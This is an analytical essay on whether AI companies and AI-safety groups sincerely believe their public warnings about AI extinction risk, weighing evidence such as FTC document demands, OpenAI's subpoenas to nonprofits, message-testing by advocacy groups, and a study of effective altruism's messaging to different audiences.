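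An investigator could use these papers to find out when the extinction passage first appeared. If it was already in the June draft, Anthropic included it before Jacob Coxon resigned. If the company added it only after Hubinger's post in September, or because the SEC asked, the passage probably reflects legal caution more than the directors' own views. METR made a similar comparison between the two versions of Anthropic's risk report.

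### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Companies choose most of what goes into a lobbying paper or a prospectus, but they have less choice when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, orders them to hand over documents. On 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House, Ruberry (2026) reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

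On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with them cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have announced any findings or filed a case.

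The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. Given its interest in safety incidents, it is most likely asking whether the companies understated the dangers of their products. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot.

An exaggerated warning could also break the law if a company used it to sell something. The nearest example is Jensen Huang's accusation about cybersecurity products. If a company had overstated a threat in advertisements for such a product, the FTC could treat this as deception. It would be harder for the FTC to do so with an essay or Senate testimony about extinction, since these are not advertisements and few people buy a chatbot subscription because of them.

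Even a successful FTC case might reveal little about whether a company believed what it said, because the agency does not have to show that the company knew its claim was false. The FTC's 1983 policy statement treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Dominion, by contrast, had to prove actual malice against Fox. A company could therefore lose an FTC case over safeguards it had honestly overrated, or win one even though its executives privately laughed at its warnings, because no customer had relied on them.

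The documents behind the case could reveal much more than its outcome. The most useful would be successive drafts of a public statement about an incident, with comments from the engineers who investigated it. If the engineers wrote that a model had probably misread its instructions and the press office changed this to an attempted escape, that would be evidence of exaggeration. Changing an attempted escape to a "technical issue" would be evidence of understatement. Marketing plans could show whether anyone proposed using fear to attract customers, though not necessarily what the staff believed.

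The FTC could question executives under oath about what they believed when they made a claim. But it would be obvious to them which answer to give, as it was to Musk and Altman. Their testimony would be stronger evidence if investigators could compare it with messages the executives had sent before the inquiry began.

The FTC is also closer to hostile than neutral towards Anthropic. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps to lead President Trump's task force on superintelligence, and Anthropic has been fighting the administration in court over the military use of its models. The company warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate scrutiny. If hostile officials searched thoroughly and found no message in which Amodei mocked his own warnings, that would count in his favour. But the demands, as described, cover incidents, safeguards and marketing, which might not include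 a private conversation about the chance of extinction. The FTC also generally keeps such material confidential unless it brings a case, so the public may not learn what it finds.

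## What is known of the private views of AI safety organisations?

Courts and regulators have forced far more private information out of AI companies than out of the charities, research institutes and campaign groups that warn about AI. Elon Musk gained access to OpenAI's files because he could claim that the company had broken a promise to him, and few people have a similar claim against a think tank. Most of these groups also have no shareholders who could sue them and don't have to publish a prospectus.

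AI safety organisations face much the same accusation as the companies. The memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 blamed the effective altruism movement for the "AI-doom pipeline." The evidence available to test the charge is mostly forum posts, published opinion research and what people in the field say about one another. In this material, people who fear AI admit more often to playing down the danger in public than to exaggerating it. But hardly any of the material is strictly private, and much of it comes from people who want their colleagues to sound more alarmed.

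### OpenAI's subpoenas

While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit in 2025, OpenAI tried to obtain some of these groups' files by sending subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*, an article from The Verge, reports that at least seven nonprofits said they had received one. They included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, and Encode, which supported California's SB 53. Many of the subpoenas apparently asked whether Musk was involved with the group or funding it, and requested the names of everyone who had ever given it money and every document it had about OpenAI's restructuring.

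Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of intimidation. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that the company served two subpoenas in early August, one on Encode and one on Calvin. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* quotes him calling the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life." OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described it as routine. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The Midas Project, another OpenAI critic, received a nearly identical subpoena that demanded its communications with journalists and lawmakers. Gizmodo, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that the documents about Musk and Meta that OpenAI wanted from Calvin do not exist.

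These demands concerned money, influence and the restructuring, not what anyone believed about the dangers of AI. A group could take Musk's money and still sincerely fear AI. An email in which a campaigner laughed at the idea of extinction might have turned up by accident, and OpenAI would have had a reason to publicise it. But lawyers looking for Musk's donations could easily have missed such an email, or never received it. Small organisations may also have learned from the episode to put less in writing.

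### Message testing

Some advocacy groups test which warnings work. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and prominent critic of the AI safety movement, sees this as part of an "AI panic campaign." The newsletter Ben's Bites summarises her argument, noting that it is presenting her point of view. In her account, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory ran surveys to find out which stories best convinced people that AI would cause human extinction. They then tailored their messages by age, gender and politics. "Dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans, and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

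Individual supporters have run tests too. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Wilson described a pilot study in which people read a roughly three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 percent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent were moderately or much more in favour of federal regulation. Wilson hoped to change public opinion by spreading material like this.

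None of this shows that the groups disbelieve what they say. Suppose the county engineer tests two flyers about the dam and prints the one that persuades more people to pack a bag. She might do this because she fears for the town, but a colleague who thought the dam was sound and wanted a bigger budget would do the same. If 80 percent of sincere campaign groups and 90 percent of insincere ones test their messages, an investigator who starts with a 20 percent estimate that a group is exaggerating should raise it only to about 22 percent on learning that the group tests its messages.

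The investigator would learn more from the wording of the rejected flyer. If both flyers give the chance of failure as one in five, the engineer has only chosen between two honest descriptions. If one says it will "certainly" fail and she prints that one because it scares people, she is exaggerating deliberately. A sincere campaigner would call the AI they fear both "dangerous" and "superintelligent". It would be more damaging to discover that a group had tested several probabilities of extinction and published the most effective one instead of the one its researchers believed.

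A commenter on the forum post *We should say more than x-risk is high* agreed with three of the movement's claims, including that existential risk is high, and called the choice of which to emphasise "a strategic consideration." Choosing claims this way may be spin, but people can do it while believing the claims they emphasise.

One of the larger tests also had a result that fits badly with the idea of a panic campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that talk of extinction has not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. They found that concern rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. A group that followed this advice would talk less about extinction, and if its staff privately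 thought extinction was the main danger, they would be understating it. They could also be exaggerating the everyday harms, so an investigator would need to know their private views on those too.

Some groups now pay to spread their message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a video creator drew 1.6 million. The newspaper calls this a change of strategy, because the movement's donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to persuade elite institutions. Payment is a reason to be careful about inferring what the creators believe, but it is little evidence of whether ControlAI is sincere, because the group would need an audience either way.

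### Do insiders hold back?

Some of the angriest criticism of AI safety groups comes from inside the field and accuses them of hiding their fear. In 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a colleague named Gabe published a post called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had discussed a halt to AGI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians. They wrote that too many of these people thought a halt would be best but unachievable, and so campaigned for something milder and kept quiet about what they really wanted in order to be taken seriously.

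Leahy and Gabe say that many in the field privately think there is more than a 10 percent chance that "we all die" unless AGI development stops, but have not said so in public. They call this lying whenever it predictably leaves other people with false beliefs. Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Safety researchers loudly endorsed these policies, which suggested that there was an acceptable way to continue development. As a result, people kept telling Leahy and Gabe that most of the field disagreed with them about stopping.

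The post is weak evidence of what any particular person believed. It names almost nobody who said these things and quotes no private messages. Leahy and Gabe single out Paul Christiano, a researcher whose work helped to shape the scaling policies, but they accuse him of silence, which leaves no public statement to compare with his private views. They also wanted allies for a halt, which gave them a reason to believe that many people secretly agreed with them.

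They also report that when they urged people who claimed to want a halt to say so publicly, some turned out to "actually want to keep racing." This makes the private remarks look less reliable, since those people may have told Leahy what he wanted to hear. If so, their private statements were insincere, and an investigator who trusted them would have wrongly concluded that these people were understating their concerns in public.

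On the Effective Altruism Forum, the most popular reply to the post objected to the word "lying." Its writer agreed that hiding a belief can mislead people but pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, OliviaJ accepted that people who hide their full views make honesty harder for everyone else, but she thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. She said she had become more sympathetic to people who work with government since moving to Washington. *On lies and liars*, a response to such critics by one of the post's authors, disputes the argument that a lie of omission is not a lie.

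The minimum wage example usefully separates a person's view of the danger from the law they ask for. A campaigner who supports a weak law has not misstated the danger. They understate it if they also say, or let people think, that the law would make AI safe enough. Leahy and Gabe accuse supporters of scaling policies of doing this, but proving it would require comparing a supporter's public and private statements about how much the policies would reduce the risk.

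Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost any other organisation. In 2025 he made a gentler version of the complaint in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, urging people to say what they believe about AI "loudly and often," even if they work in policy. He thinks listeners can tell when a speaker is ashamed of a worry, and take it less seriously. The reticence he describes resembles Kuran's preference falsification, except that the hidden belief is an alarming one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed, but thought this was mostly a matter of personal confidence. If so, a campaigner who sounds hesitant may just be nervous rather than hiding a more alarming opinion.

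#### A disagreement that looks like concealment

In 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, complained of a "culture of caginess" around Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruism. Bensinger accepts that the leaders of these organisations have said frightening things, but objects that they say them where few people will notice. Dario Amodei gave his 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" when asked on stage, and Anthropic has never put a warning like that at the top of its website. Bensinger wants to judge an organisation by the average of its statements, weighted by how prominently it publishes each one.

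That rule is useful because it would make the choice of public text less arbitrary than it was in the OpenAI and Anthropic comparisons. It would not settle whether a speaker is hiding anything, because companies also give little space to dangers their leaders think are unlikely.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended the people Bensinger had criticised. In a reply that Bensinger quotes, Alexander said that they had said they were extremely worried, but had declined to call the situation hopeless because "they genuinely believe something different from you." Bensinger answered that he had never asked them to call it hopeless. He also apologised for seeming to criticise everyone at Open Philanthropy, and said that many of its past and present staff had very reasonable views.

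Bensinger then published another exchange, which shows how badly insiders can misjudge one another. He had read a short book review by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and concluded that MacAskill "isn't too worried" about AI. The researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that the same review called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important." Shlegeris thought that MacAskill put this risk at about 5 percent and considered a risk of that size far too high. Bensinger thanked him for the correction.

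A professional communicator in the same small field got MacAskill's opinion wrong even though it was in print. Claims about what colleagues believe but won't say in public are harder to check, so they deserve less trust. MIRI staff think the danger is extreme, so to them a person who honestly believes the risk is 5 percent can seem to be playing down a much larger one.

### Effective altruism and its two audiences

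The most detailed evidence of understatement is in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023). Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, and based her paper on 4,836 texts. She argues that from the start, the movement told the public and new recruits about global poverty and the charities that fight it most cheaply, for example by handing out mosquito nets, while committed members heard much more about existential risk, especially from AI.

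Anyone could have read Gleiberman's texts, because she did not enter any password-protected channels. But 1,197 of the texts come from three forums where members mostly talked to each other. She expected people to be more candid there than in interviews, because the movement's central organisation coaches members on how to deal with journalists. She quotes several members discussing what the public should hear.

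| Year | Writer | Advice or admission |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | "Utilitymonster," a leader of the charity-pledge group Giving What We Can | Talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" |
| 2015 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI | Existential risk "cannot be the public face" of the movement |
| 2015 | Scott Alexander | Supporters should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces" |
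| 2018 | Jonas Vollmer, on his fundraising group | It puts the long-term future first, but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities" |

These remarks are hard to reconcile with a plot to frighten people. Someone who had invented a danger to gain money or influence would want the public to hear about it, but these writers thought that talking about AI would drive away recruits and donors. They also made this embarrassing admission where outsiders could find it. By the definitions used here, their behaviour was closer to understatement than exaggeration, though they mostly kept quiet about the danger rather than calling it small, which Mearsheimer would class as concealment.

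Gleiberman writes that those who put the long-term future first do so out of "genuine conviction." But she suggests that an earlier group, the transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits, framed their enthusiasm for AI in terms of safety to win academic respect. Even if she is right that talk of danger was partly framing, people can both want and fear a technology, and they would have had no reason to keep quiet about a framing meant to win over the public.

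Her study has weaknesses as a test of private belief. She picked quotations to illustrate an argument and, unlike a study modelled on the ExxonMobil research, did not count how many members said the opposite. She also combines statements from many people, and a movement's leaders may disagree with one another. Her best example involving a single speaker is Nick Beckstead, who led the first American chapter of Giving What We Can. In 2010 and 2011 he presented himself in the media as a campaigner against poverty, while his doctoral research was increasingly about existential risk. But he was speaking for a group whose members pledged to give to the poor, so he may only have been describing its work.

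MacAskill is a less convincing example. In 2012 he wrote approvingly that the arguments about existential risk often persuaded newcomers to the movement. A decade later, promoting a book about future generations, he said that the idea of helping them "initially left me cold." Gleiberman thinks MacAskill's publicity campaign supported a false story that the movement discovered AI late. But "initially" could easily refer to a time before 2012, so the two statements don't necessarily conflict.

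Many members say they simply changed their minds. A 2017 survey of the movement's participants found that newcomers typically focused on poverty first and branched out later, and one member told the forum that he "never felt duped." Others felt tricked, or feared that people would. The researcher Jan Kulveit wrote that the gap between the public material and the leaders' views reminded him of "a conspiracy or a church." The movement now advises local groups to avoid giving the impression of a "bait and switch." The interest in AI was public by 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has ranked it among the world's most pressing problems since that year.

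Members might also have professed more fear of AI than they felt. One contributor to the forum said that fighting malaria had attracted him to the movement, but that all the clever people he trusted seemed to care about the long-term future, and he felt "a vague obligation to join in too." Another claimed that people who worked on the far future were generally cleverer than those who worked on poverty. In that atmosphere, some members will have agreed with the leaders in order to be well thought of. This weakens the forums as evidence about ordinary members, but it does not explain why the leaders set that example.

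Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* uses Gleiberman's findings to accuse the effective altruism movement of raising money for the poor when its real interest was AI, while the forum post *EA is more than longtermism* argues that the movement still has other causes. If Techdirt is right, donors have a serious complaint about where their money went. But that complaint assumes the leaders cared about AI all along, so it can't also support the charge that they were faking their concern.

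The movement has since become much more open about AI, and its members still discuss how to present it. In 2022 MacAskill recommended promoting "a diversity of memes that we believe" and seeing which ones caught on. This differs from exaggeration as long as he and his colleagues promote only ideas they believe.

### Russell's anecdote

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, campaigns for AI regulation and is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the heads of AI companies say in private, "I wish I could stop." He said one of them thought the outlook so grim that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would make governments regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell says that the executive did not expect governments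 to step in until such a disaster happened.

The two versions agree on the main point, but Russell could still have misheard or misremembered the remark. He does not name the executive, so nobody can ask the man what he meant or compare the remark with his public statements. Russell also has an interest in the story, because an executive who privately wants regulation supports his own argument. According to Fortune (2026), he considers it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies take such risks.

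The executive may have been performing too. He might well tell a famous critic that he would stop if governments made him, because that excuses his continuing to build a technology he calls deadly without committing him to anything. If Russell's account is accurate, the remark is slight evidence against the idea that this executive secretly thinks AI is harmless. It is weaker evidence of how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, because he was mainly predicting what governments would do.

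### Comparing the odds

Private estimates of the risk would be easier than anecdotes to compare with public warnings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that AI researchers have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far higher. An anonymous survey of staff at safety organisations could test whether they give lower figures in private. It would have to use the same question as the public figures and include calm staff as well as worried ones. The AI Impacts survey of 2022 can't test this, because its respondents were machine learning researchers in general.

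A number in a private message can be mistaken for the writer's estimate of the risk. In a 2022 post that Gleiberman quotes, a member of the movement named Nanda argued that a chance of at least 1 percent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in his lifetime was enough to justify the movement's main activities. Nanda was giving the lowest risk at which his argument would still work, and his own estimate could have been much higher. Comparing his figure with a public warning of 20 percent would therefore not show a twentyfold exaggeration.
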